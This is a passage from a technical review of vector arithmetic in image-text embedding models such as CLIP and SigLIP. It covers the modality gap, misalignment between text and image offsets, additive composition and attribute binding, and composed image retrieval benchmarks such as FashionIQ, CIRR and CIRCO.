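A gap between averages is a crude description of how text and image vectors differ, since they could differ by more than a constant offset. Dhimoïla and colleagues looked for such differences with their sparse autoencoders, which represented each vector using about 20 directions from a learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on a million images and their captions, with a small reward for using the same directions for an image and its caption.

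They then measured the energy of each direction, its average squared strength, separately for images and for texts. They counted a direction as shared if neither modality accounted for more than 95% of its energy. Most directions were shared and had moderate energy. The strongest each belonged to a single modality, and those of the same modality were nearly parallel, with an average cosine above 0.9. They act as a constant that marks a vector as an image or as a text, which is close to the average in the simple picture. Weaker single-modality directions carry information of their own. One is active for badly cropped photos, and others for names in captions.

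To test arithmetic, they used FashionIQ, a collection in which each query has a photo of a garment, a caption describing a change, and a photo of the garment that the change should lead to. The caption is a single text like "is not red but blue", so the text average doesn't cancel. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared the plain sum with a version that adds only the shared part of the caption's vector. The score is the average of Recall@10 and Recall@50, as a percentage:

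| Model | Caption alone | Photo alone | Plain sum | Photo + shared part of caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 49.9 | 56.7 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| CLIP, large | 53.6 | 63.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 61.0 | 64.7 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 63.0 | 66.9 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| SigLIP | 60.1 | 68.6 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 79.8 |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Restricting the sum to shared directions improved every model's score, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The unrestricted sum already scored 10 to 15 points higher than the photo alone, so it provided almost all the benefit of arithmetic.

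Restricting the sums moved the query vectors much more than it changed the rankings. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured how far each query lies from its tenth-nearest target image, and how accurately that distance alone separates queries from real image vectors. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the distance does not separate them at all. The plain sums scored between 0.86 and 0.99 and the restricted sums between 0.61 and 0.77. The plain sums therefore lie far outside the image region but still retrieve nearly the same garments as the restricted sums, as the argument from a constant predicts. Dhimoïla and colleagues stress that the modality part varies between images and could reorder the results, but this rarely seems to matter on FashionIQ.

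They also removed the single-modality directions from every image and text vector. This nearly closed the gap, and they say it didn't harm performance, which is roughly true for the larger models. For the small CLIP, however, the share of searches that ranked the right match first fell from 88.2% to 76.0% on held-out captions from LAION, the web collection that supplied the dictionaries' training data. Subtracting each modality's average instead raised the share from 88.2% to 89.8%, although the two sets of vectors still had different shapes. Matching averages is therefore a weak test of whether images and texts overlap, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* also points out.

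### Offsets that point in different directions

Even where position is no obstacle, how well a text offset works on an image depends on offset alignment. Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025), in *AIR*, measure the lack of it as

misalignment = 1 − cos(image offset, text offset)

For the change from cats to dogs, the image offset is the average vector of dog pictures minus the average vector of cat pictures. The text offset is the vector of "a photo of a dog" minus that of "a photo of a cat". The misalignment is 0 if the two offsets point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The overall image and text averages that define the modality gap cancel in the subtractions, so the misalignment does not depend on where the images and texts lie in the space.

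Contrastive training puts only a loose limit on it. Write I and T for the image and text vectors of two concepts, cat and dog. Multiplying out the dot product of the offsets gives

(I(dog) − I(cat)) · (T(dog) − T(cat)) = [I(dog)·T(dog) − I(dog)·T(cat)] + [I(cat)·T(cat) − I(cat)·T(dog)]

Each bracket is positive if that image is more similar to the right text than to the wrong one. If a model matches both images correctly, its offsets must therefore be less than 90 degrees apart, but any angle below that is possible. Suppose that each image has a cosine of 0.30 with the right text and 0.20 with the wrong one, so that the dot product of the offsets is 0.20. If the two images have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and the two texts do too, both offsets have a length of 0.63 and the misalignment is 0.5. If those cosines are 0.5 instead, both offsets have a length of 1 and the misalignment is 0.8,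 even though the matching is equally good.

Liu and colleagues measured misalignment in eight models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, on pairs of categories from six image collections. They also measured the distance between the two concepts, as 1 minus the cosine between their average image vectors. In every model and every collection, misalignment tended to grow with distance. In ImageNet, for example, they compared two changes with the same end point:

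| Change | Distance between concepts | Misalignment | Angle between offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Terrier to Bernese Mountain Dog | 0.307 | 0.285 | 44° |
| Grey Wolf to Bernese Mountain Dog | 0.426 | 0.576 | 65° |

Random error alone would probably give the opposite trend, since a fixed amount of error matters less in a long offset than in a short one. Liu and colleagues suggest that nearby concepts lie in a smooth part of the space, where a small step is similar for images and texts, while a long step crosses regions that the two encoders distort differently. They didn't test this explanation.

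The paper draws a parallel with words, where analogies work better between similar words. But much of that effect comes from how 3CosAdd scores its answers. Misalignment depends only on the directions of the offsets, so it isn't automatically lower for similar concepts. The figures may also understate the misalignment in typical use, because averaging over all the pictures of a category removes details of individual photos, such as the background, that an edit to one photo has to deal with.

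### Editing pictures with a text offset

Misalignment matters most for methods that use a text offset to steer an image generator. NADA, for example, retrains a generator of dog pictures until it produces cats, without any cat pictures. It minimises the directional loss

1 − cos(vector of the new picture − vector of the old one, T(cat) − T(dog))

The loss compares two differences, so the modality gap cancels out. The loss still assumes that the text offset is the right direction for images. A generator that brought the loss to zero would move its images exactly along the text offset, even where that direction is wrong. With the misalignment between Grey Wolf and Bernese Mountain Dog, each step of length 1 along the text offset would go 0.42 in the right direction and 0.91 at right angles to it. For the terrier, the figures would be 0.71 and 0.70. The part at right angles has to show up as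 an unrequested change. In examples from Liu and colleagues, NADA gave thick eyebrows to people it was turning into Pixar characters.

Their own method, also called AIR, uses the finding that short steps are better aligned. It works as follows:

1. Train the generator with the ordinary text offset for a while, so that its pictures move part of the way.
2. Take the current pictures as an intermediate point, called an anchor.
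3. Learn a text description of the anchor. No existing phrase means "partly a cat", so AIR adjusts the numerical inputs of the text encoder until the text offset between two successive anchors matches the image offset between them.
4. Compute a new text offset from the anchor to the target, add it to the training, and repeat with later anchors.

Liu and colleagues compared the guidance with the true image offset for two changes for which they had enough real pictures of the target. The misalignment was 0.68 with NADA and 0.49 with AIR for turning adults into babies, and 0.54 and 0.26 for turning dogs into cats. Two other methods did no better than NADA. The comparison favours AIR somewhat, because it uses AIR's last and shortest step, where the alignment should be best anyway.

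The generated pictures also improved. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, fell from 68.4 to 62.1 for babies and from 70.9 to 56.2 for cats. This is stronger evidence for AIR than its better scores in CLIP's space, because CLIP also guided the training.

### Training on described differences

A single sentence can also describe a change, in place of a difference between two text embeddings. In *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024) trained PC-CLIP to align the embedding of such a sentence with the matching image offset.

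They paired up 1,000 captioned COCO images, gave each pair's captions to the language model Llama 2, and asked it to describe the visual difference. Filtering out poor answers left about 560,000 descriptions. They then fine-tuned CLIP with its usual contrastive loss, replacing the image with the difference between two image vectors and the caption with the description. They trained only the text encoder, so the image vectors and their offsets did not change.

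Their main test gives the model two photos and a statement such as "The first image is larger". The model is right if the vector of the statement has a positive dot product with the offset between the photos, in the correct order. Guessing gets 50%. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on COCO captions | PC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of animals | 51.7 | 50.9 | 58.5 |
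| Size of animals | 54.9 | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| Differences between birds | 53.3 | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Yellow or blue flowers | 53.0 | 53.6 | 64.9 |

CLIP barely beats chance, even on the colours of flowers, though it could presumably match each photo to "a yellow flower" or "a blue flower". It does poorly on these questions because a statement about a difference is still a text, so its vector includes the text average, while the difference between two photo vectors has no comparable component. PC-CLIP scores 7 to 14 points higher than CLIP but still gets about a third of the questions wrong.

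For pairs of classes that CLIP often confuses, Sam and colleagues also compared the difference of the two text vectors, T(A) − T(B), with the vector of a sentence describing how A differs from B. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) ranged from 0.92 to 1.19 across five datasets with CLIP and from 0.73 to 1.07 with PC-CLIP. It was lower with PC-CLIP on every dataset, but a distance of 1 means the vectors are perpendicular, so the two remain almost unrelated in most cases. These averages cover only three pairs of classes per dataset.

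The improvement does make one kind of arithmetic more useful. If a model confuses class A with class B, one can correct the vector for A with what is known about B:

new T(A) = α · T(A) + (1 − α) · (T(B) − T(how B differs from A))

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old vector remains. On the six most confused classes of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photos, this correction raised PC-CLIP's accuracy by 7.0 points and lowered CLIP's by 3.4. On flowers it added 9.4 points for PC-CLIP and 3.0 for CLIP. In another test, Sam and colleagues added the vector of a colour to the vector of an object and generated a picture from the sum. A language model that graded the pictures from 1 to 5 gave them an average of 1.75 with the original text encoder and 2.33 with the PC-CLIP version.

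Sam and colleagues' tests support the claim that CLIP doesn't place a sentence describing the difference between two images near the difference between their embeddings. This is narrower than their claim that CLIP, unlike word embeddings, doesn't satisfy analogies. The original CLIP answers about a third of SIMAT's queries using an offset between two words, and the offsets that Liu and colleagues measured are well short of perpendicular. Sam and colleagues didn't measure whether PC-CLIP's ordinary text offsets, such as "red" minus "blue", agree better with the image offsets. Llama 2 wrote the descriptions in their training data from captions alone. When another language model compared 300 of these descriptions with the photos, most lost marks for missing background details, which captions seldom mention.

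## Sums of concepts and the problem of binding

The image edits described so far change one thing in a picture. Additive composition is the claim that a whole vector is close to a sum of vectors for its concepts, so that the vector of a red cube, for example, is close to a vector for red plus a vector for cube. CLIP's vectors weren't designed to have this property, unlike the caption vectors of Kiros and colleagues.

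### How sums relate to offsets

Write r and b for the parts that stand for red and blue, and c and s for those that stand for cube and sphere. Changing red to blue then gives

v(blue cube) − v(red cube) = (b + c) − (r + c) = b − r
v(blue sphere) − v(red sphere) = (b + s) − (r + s) = b − r

If the embedding of a coloured shape is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, swapping the colour always adds the same vector, because the shape cancels. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) proved the converse in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*. If every swap adds a vector that doesn't depend on the other attributes, then every embedding is a sum of attribute vectors.

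Additivity is a stronger claim than a constant offset for one relation. A constant plural offset does not imply constant offsets for gender or tense, whereas in an additive set every attribute has its own offset, constant in both length and direction. If the vectors for 100 objects made from ten colours and ten shapes are additive, they span at most 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 dimensions.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, give a formula for what a sum leaves out. They split the vector of *woman* into the average of the four words *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, a part for gender, a part for royalty, and an interaction term:

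¼ · (woman − man − queen + king)

The interaction term is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, which is the condition for the parallelogram to hold. In the invented example that illustrated 3CosAdd, the term is (0.25, 0, −0.75). Its length is 0.79, about a third of the length of the gender part.

### Ideal words in CLIP

Trager and colleagues' 2023 paper was the first systematic test of additive composition in CLIP. To find the component for *green*, they embedded captions about many green things, averaged the vectors and subtracted the average over all captions. They call the result an ideal word, which differs from CLIP's vector for the word "green". Together with the overall average, the ideal words give the closest additive approximation to the original caption vectors.

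The phrase "a photo of a green house" shows the difference, because *house* affects the meaning of *green*. Trager and colleagues computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, then gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the sum for green and house instead of the prompt's own vector. In the sum, *green* meant the colour, as it does with most objects.

They also classified photographs that carry two labels, an attribute and an object. MIT-States contains objects in various states, and UT Zappos contains shoes. One method compared each photo with a caption for every possible pair. The others scored the attribute and the object separately and added the scores, using either the vectors of ordinary captions such as "image of a [object]" or ideal words. The percentages of correct answers were:

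| Collection | Method | Both labels | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Caption for every pair | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 |
| MIT-States | Ordinary captions, added | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| MIT-States | Ideal words, added | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 |
| UT Zappos | Caption for every pair | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| UT Zappos | Ordinary captions, added | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words, added | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

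On MIT-States, 360 ideal words did better than the 28,175 caption vectors they approximate, probably because averaging removes quirks of individual captions. All the scores are low, so the test shows that sums lose little of the limited information CLIP captures about these photos.

Another test combined images and text to find a photo of one particular garment in a described situation, given five example photos of the garment. Trager and colleagues took the vector of a sentence about "a shirt" and added the average of the five photos minus the average of all shirt photos. This applies an image offset to a text, the reverse of the SIMAT edits. The method scored a mean reciprocal rank of 37.0%, compared with 28.4% for an earlier method that trains a new word for each garment. Without subtracting the average of all shirt photos, it scored 22.1%, so most of the benefit came from using an offset.

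Trager and colleagues also explain when text vectors should be additive. CLIP's training treats exp(x·y) as proportional to the probability that image x and caption y belong together. If y is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, exp(x·y) is the product of a colour factor and an object factor. So if the image vectors span the space, the text vectors are additive exactly when colour and object are independent given any image. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a photo of a single red car, but it is false for a photo of a red cube and a blue sphere, because a caption that mentions red should also mention the cube. They prove that sums still give the right answer under a weaker condition, that the best colour is the same whichever object the caption names, but the photo of the cube and the sphere violates that condition too.

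### The argument that sums are necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that a model needs additive vectors if it is to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person on top of a cat. They consider a fixed image encoder and one linear classifier per concept. CLIP's zero-shot classification has this form, with text vectors as the classifiers. The argument has three premises:

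- Divisibility: for every combination of values, the space contains some point that the classifiers label with exactly that combination.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of the combinations are right about all of them.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give every image the same probabilities.

The proof covers two-valued concepts and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. It shows that the image vectors must be sums of one part per concept, and that the offsets of different concepts must be perpendicular.

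The perpendicular part is easiest to see with two concepts, where any three of the four objects form a permitted training set. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Place the red cube at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0), the red sphere at (0, 1) and the blue sphere at (2, 1), which makes a rectangle. Now slant it by moving the spheres to (1, 1) and (3, 1). Both arrangements are additive, but the colour boundaries differ:

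| Object left out of training | Boundary in the rectangle | Boundary in the slanted version |
|---|---|---|
| Blue sphere | x = 1 | x − y = 1 |
| Red cube | x = 1 | x − y = 1 |
| Blue cube | x = 1 | x = 2, straight through the blue cube |
| Red sphere | x = 1 | x = 1, straight through the red sphere |

The boundary in the slanted version depends on which object is missing, and in two cases it fails to classify that object. Only the rectangle satisfies stability and transferability.

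The argument depends heavily on stability, a demanding premise. No real model has to give identical probabilities after every possible retraining, and developers train an encoder once, on one dataset. Uselis and colleagues call the premise an idealisation and leave approximate stability to future work. The requirement therefore applies to a perfect generaliser. A model that usually handles new combinations could have vectors that are only roughly additive.

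Real models are only roughly additive. Uselis and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (an image encoder trained without text) on three collections of images that vary systematically in properties such as shape, position and colour. They measured R², the share of the variation among vectors that a sum of parts reproduces, after discarding variation irrelevant to the classifiers. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions within one concept had an average similarity of about 0.54, and directions from different concepts 0.09 to 0.12. The similarity between different concepts was 0.32 in an untrained network, so training does bring their directions closer to right angles.

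Models with a higher R² also recognised more of the combinations that were missing from their classifiers' training data. This fits the theory, but a generally better encoder could score higher on both measures without one causing the other.

### A high cosine is not enough

A more direct test compares the vector of a whole with the sum of the vectors of its parts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran this test on 5,000 word pairs such as *bird* and *swamp*. They computed the cosine between the vector of "a photo of a bird, swamp" and the sum of the vectors of "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". For word2vec and BERT, they used the words alone. They conclude that the text encoders of image-text models behave almost like word2vec.

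Their own figures weaken that conclusion. If two unit vectors have a cosine of s, each has a cosine of √((1 + s)/2) with their sum. The last column of the table gives the score, calculated with this formula, of a model that ignored one of the two words.

| Text encoder | Between the two words | Phrase and sum | One word alone and sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
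| CLIP, base | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLIP, large | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Only word2vec scores well above the last column. It has no separate vector for a phrase like "bird, swamp", so its phrase vector is presumably already a combination of word vectors. CLIP's 0.90 is high mainly because all its text vectors are similar. R² is a better measure because it subtracts the average vector first.

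The same caution applies to images. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 composite images by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared the embedding of each composite with those of its two parts. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 for SigLIP 2, 0.8 for CLIP and 0.65 for DINOv2, but it would also be higher for a model whose embeddings lie in a narrower cone.

Their practical result is better evidence. They averaged the vectors of images showing one object on many random backgrounds, which should leave the object's part plus a constant. They retrained the encoder to output that average for the object on any background, then trained a bird classifier on photos in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 19.6% to 92.2%, compared with 64.1% from training on the same composite images with ordinary labels.

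### Red cube, blue sphere

Recording which attribute belongs to which object is called binding, and sums of attributes can't do it. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere and a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere have the same four parts:

(r + c) + (b + s) = (b + c) + (r + s)

A purely additive embedding therefore gives both scenes the same vector, and no classifier or search method can tell them apart afterwards.

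The solution to the binding problem is to make each object's vector more than the sum of its attribute vectors. Suppose the first number in the vector is 3 for red and 1 for blue, and the second is 3 for cube and 1 for sphere. A third number is an interaction term, positive for the red cube and the blue sphere and negative for the red sphere and the blue cube.

| Object or scene | Without interaction | With interaction |
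|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0.5) |
| Blue sphere | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Blue cube | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, −0.5) |
| Red sphere | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, −0.5) |
| Red cube + blue sphere | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 1) |
| Blue cube + red sphere | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4, −1) |

Each scene is still a sum of its objects, but the sign of the third number now shows which colour goes with which shape. The difference between the scenes, (0, 0, 2), is four times the interaction term of the red cube in the formula of Trager and colleagues. The two scenes therefore have different vectors exactly when the analogy red cube : blue cube :: red sphere : blue sphere does not form a parallelogram, so a sum of objects cannot represent binding if vector arithmetic on those objects is exact.

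Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no joint space of CLIP's kind can both recognise objects and bind attributes to them. Their proof goes as follows:

1. The ideal vector for a picture of two objects is as similar as possible to the vectors of both and as dissimilar as possible to all others. That makes it the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1.
2. The vector of a red cube is the cube's vector, slightly shrunk, plus some amount of the text vector for red. The amount depends only on how similar cubes are to red in general, so it is the same for any two objects without a typical colour.
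3. Adding up two coloured objects therefore gives the same result whichever colour belongs to which.

The proof assumes that the vectors are exactly at these optimal points, but a model can recognise objects without this. To recognise a cube, it only has to score "cube" above the words for things that aren't in the picture, and (4, 4, 1) can do that as well as (4, 4, 0). Kang and colleagues show that their result still holds with random noise in step 2, but an interaction term is systematic, so this doesn't cover it. They have shown that one natural way of placing the vectors excludes binding, which is less than they claim.

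### A bag of words between images and texts

CLIP fails at binding in its normal use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether it could match images of two objects to the right caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. It was correct 56% of the time on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, which has realistic coloured animals. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. One would expect this from a bag of words, which records which words occur but not how they are arranged.

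They then tested image and text vectors separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to read its colour from the vector of a two-object scene, and tested it on combinations that were not in the training data. Chance accuracy with eight colours is 12%. The classifiers reached 96% on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE from image vectors, and 100% on both from text vectors.

The text result is less impressive when compared with a control. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and the same kind of classifier still scored 66% on their image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. Any large vector evidently keeps some binding information, so the text result exceeds this bag-of-words control by less than it exceeds chance.

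The search test is harder to pass by accident. Each image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also had a single red sphere. That sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a bag-of-words representation would hardly change. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching images to captions did no better than chance.

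Both the image and text embeddings contain the binding information, but in different directions. The directions that the classifiers used for images had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.20 with those they used for texts. In the worked example, this amounts to storing the interaction in the third number for images and in a fourth for texts. The image of the red cube and blue sphere is (4, 4, 1, 0), the right caption is (4, 4, 0, 1) and the swapped caption is (4, 4, 0, −1). Both captions have a dot product of 32 with the image.

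Moving the fourth number into the third place would break the tie, giving the right caption a score of 33 and the swapped one 31. Koishigarina and colleagues tried the equivalent on CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and trained one matrix to multiply the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on unseen examples rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

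This contradicts Kang and colleagues' prediction that re-projecting CLIP's vectors could not help. The gains on ordinary photos were smaller. On a benchmark of attributes in real images, a matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy from 63% to 69%, but classification of single objects got slightly worse.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, investigated how CLIP stores this information. They propose that a scene's vector is approximately the sum of its objects' vectors, and that an object's vector is approximately the sum of its attributes' vectors. They estimated an object's vector by averaging the vectors of all two-object scenes that contain it. In a second version, they averaged separately for each position the object can take. The table shows R² for both versions, with the position-specific one second.

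| Vectors | Scenes as sums of objects | Objects as sums of attributes | Scenes as sums of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Untrained, text | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| Untrained, images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

Attributes alone account for most of the variation in CLIP's text vectors, and objects add 7 or 8 points. For images, objects add 13 points in the position-specific version and far more in the other version. The position-specific figures need some care in interpretation, because parts like "red on the left" and "cube on the left" would themselves record which attribute belongs to which object.

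Uselis and colleagues tested whether the extra part contains the binding information by subtracting components and training new linear classifiers on what remained. When they removed the attribute parts from CLIP's image vectors, accuracy on attributes fell from 94% to 5%, but accuracy on whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. For text vectors, accuracy on objects stayed at 99%. Removing the object vectors destroyed the information about both attributes and objects. So an object's vector contains something specific to its combination of attributes, like the third number in the example.

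An untrained image network showed the same pattern with lower accuracy. Its accuracy on objects fell from 71% to 66% when the attribute parts were removed. The experiment therefore shows where the binding information is, but training created only part of that information.

### Replacing one object

If scenes are sums of objects, one can replace an object by subtraction and addition:

new scene = scene − v(red cube) + v(green cube)

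The result should be the vector of a scene with a green cube and everything else unchanged. This tests binding as well as addition. If the original scene contains a red cube and a blue sphere, a sum of attributes could not distinguish the intended green cube and blue sphere from a blue cube and a green sphere.

For each edited vector, Uselis and colleagues looked for the nearest real scene and checked whether linear classifiers identified the right objects from the vector. The table shows the percentages of correct results for CLIP, first with object vectors averaged over two-object scenes and then with vectors of scenes that contain only the object in question. CLEVR-2D is a version of CLEVR with flat shapes.

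| Scenes | Nearest scene, averaged | Nearest scene, single object | Classifiers, averaged | Classifiers, single object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 99 | 96 | 99 | 69 |
| CLEVR | 100 | 97 | 98 | 86 |
| CLEVR-2D | 99 | 97 | 98 | 92 |
| PUG:SPARE | 86 | – | 94 | – |

The single-object columns are the cleaner test, because the averages include the scenes that the edit should reach. The scores are still far above SIMAT's, partly because the task is easier. CLEVR has only 576 such scenes, made from eight colours and three shapes, whereas SIMAT uses varied photographs. The edits also stay within one modality, so the text and image offsets don't have to agree.

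Sums that cross modalities do much worse. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) describes a search whose query was the average of separate text vectors for the objects in a scene. Recall@10 fell from 0.230 with ordinary CLIP to 0.094, although each object's text vector worked almost perfectly by itself. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) attribute such limits to the different geometries of image and text vectors, which they think prevent an image vector from being fully rebuilt from text concepts. Their method aims only to preserve the similarities between images.

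### Binding for objects never seen

A model could bind by memorising a separate interaction term for every combination it meets. Uselis and colleagues think CLIP does roughly this. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the attributes present, then tested them on scenes made only of new combinations. The predicted vectors carried the right attributes more than 80% of the time once the networks had seen over 30% of the objects. For images, they carried the right objects less than 20% of the time. If the terms are idiosyncratic to each encoder, there is little reason to expect the image and text terms for a new object to match. The matrix of Koishigarina and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they tested binding but not generalisation to new combinations.

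Encoders that represent each scene as a single vector can learn to bind attributes to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, most of them written as lists of attribute codes, and tested the encoders only on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them to bind attributes in the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

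The vectors of these successful models fit a formula that adds a sum of attribute vectors to an entry-by-entry product of attribute vectors. The product gives each combination of attributes its own term, which need not be stored separately because the same few attribute vectors generate all the terms. Across about 500 trained models, those that bound the attributes of new objects better also fitted the formula better. Korchinski and colleagues' model of word analogies also has such a product, which disrupts the analogy king − man + woman. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the formula to CLIP, it recovered the attributes of new objects but almost never which attributes belonged together.

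## What composed image retrieval scores show

A SIMAT query changes one word of a photo's caption, for example from *chair* to *bench*. In composed image retrieval, the user gives a reference photo and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "make it red". The system must find an image that follows the instruction and otherwise matches the photo. The simplest method adds the vectors of the photo and the instruction, and researchers use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

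### Three benchmarks

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested vector sums on FashionIQ, a garment collection covering dresses, shirts and tops. A typical instruction is "is shiny and silver with shorter sleeves". Each query has one correct image.

CIRR, introduced in *Image Retrieval on Real-life Images with Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models* (Liu, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2021), covers everyday scenes. The dataset groups similar photos into sets of six. For selected pairs within each set, crowd workers wrote a sentence that leads from one photo to the other and to no other photo in the set, such as "Remove the chair, make the dog sit in an open box." The paper reports Recall@K over the whole collection and also subset recall, which ranks only the other five photos in the set, so random guessing gets a subset Recall@1 of 20%.

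In a large collection, several images may fit a query, but a benchmark with one correct image per query counts the others as errors. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (Baldrati, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced CIRCO, a benchmark with an average of 4.5 correct images per query. It has 1,020 queries and 123,403 photos from COCO. Its score, mean average precision at K (mAP@K), gives more credit for correct images near the top of the results. Suppose a query has four correct images and two of them appear in the top five results, at ranks 1 and 4. The precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the query scores (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375.

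### Why "make it red" is not a concept vector

CLIP was trained to place a text near the images it describes, but "make it red" doesn't describe an image. The instruction also doesn't specify what to remove. A blue dress needs the offset *red* − *blue* and a green dress needs *red* − *green*, but the instruction has the same vector for both. Adding that vector to the image embedding may still retrieve a red dress if it shifts the result far enough towards red.

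Other instructions defeat the sum whatever their vector is. One CIRR instruction asks for the same computer with a "different finish". Let S and B be photos of a silver and a black computer, S′ and B′ other photos of the same two kinds, and t the vector of the instruction. A search that starts from S should rank B′ above S′, and a search that starts from B should do the reverse:

B′·S + B′·t > S′·S + S′·t
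S′·B + S′·t > B′·B + B′·t

Adding the two lines cancels every term with t and leaves

B′·S + S′·B > S′·S + B′·B

The sum can therefore find the right photo in both searches only if photos of computers with different finishes are more alike than photos of computers with the same finish. Otherwise at least one search fails, even if the text is given more weight.

Liu and colleagues found that 52% of CIRR's instructions make a comparison ("a bigger pub"), 29% involve a number and 12% a negation. In *Thinking Before Retrieving*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that phrases like "replace X with Y" and "instead of X" name something that must not appear in the target image. Their system lists these forbidden terms, then checks its description of the target against the list.

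### Photo, instruction and sum

Baldrati and colleagues measured how far each input gets by itself, using a small version of CLIP. All scores are percentages:

| Query vector | FashionIQ, Recall@10 | CIRR, Recall@1 | CIRR, subset Recall@1 | CIRCO, mAP@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo alone | 5.9 | 6.9 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Instruction alone | 18.7 | 21.8 | 62.2 | 2.6 |
| Plain sum | 14.8 | 11.7 | 32.8 | 2.7 |

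On FashionIQ and CIRR, adding the reference photo's embedding to the instruction's gives worse results than searching with the instruction alone. One likely reason is that cosine similarities vary more between two CLIP image embeddings than between an image and a text embedding, so the photo dominates an equally weighted sum and the search returns near copies of it. In a CIRR set, all the photos resemble the reference, and searching with the photo alone does no better than guessing.

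Dhimoïla and colleagues found the opposite on FashionIQ, where a plain sum of the image and text embeddings scored higher than either embedding alone. Their scores were also about three times as high for a similar CLIP model, so they evidently set up the search differently, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

### Better ways to combine them

*A Comprehensive Survey on Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) sorts methods that need no hand-labelled examples into three groups. Some turn the photo into a made-up word, some train on automatically generated examples, and some only combine existing models.

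SEARLE, by Baldrati and colleagues, belongs to the first group. It looks for a numerical input for an invented word S that brings the vector of "a photo of S" close to the photo's vector. It then embeds "a photo of S that is playing with a red ball" and searches with the resulting vector. This combines the photo and the text inside the text encoder, where S can interact with the other words.

For this to work, the invented word S has to behave like an ordinary word as well as match its photo. Without the extra training term that makes it do so, S still retrieved its own photo 99.7% of the time, but Recall@1 on CIRR's validation queries fell from 23.5% to 19.3%.

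The method of Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2025), in *PDV*, needs no training and stays closest to vector arithmetic. It starts from systems that describe the desired image in words. One of these, from *Vision-by-Language for Training-Free Compositional Image Retrieval* (2023), captions the photo and has a language model rewrite the caption according to the instruction. The prompt directional vector is the difference between the two captions:

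Δ = T(rewritten caption) − T(original caption)

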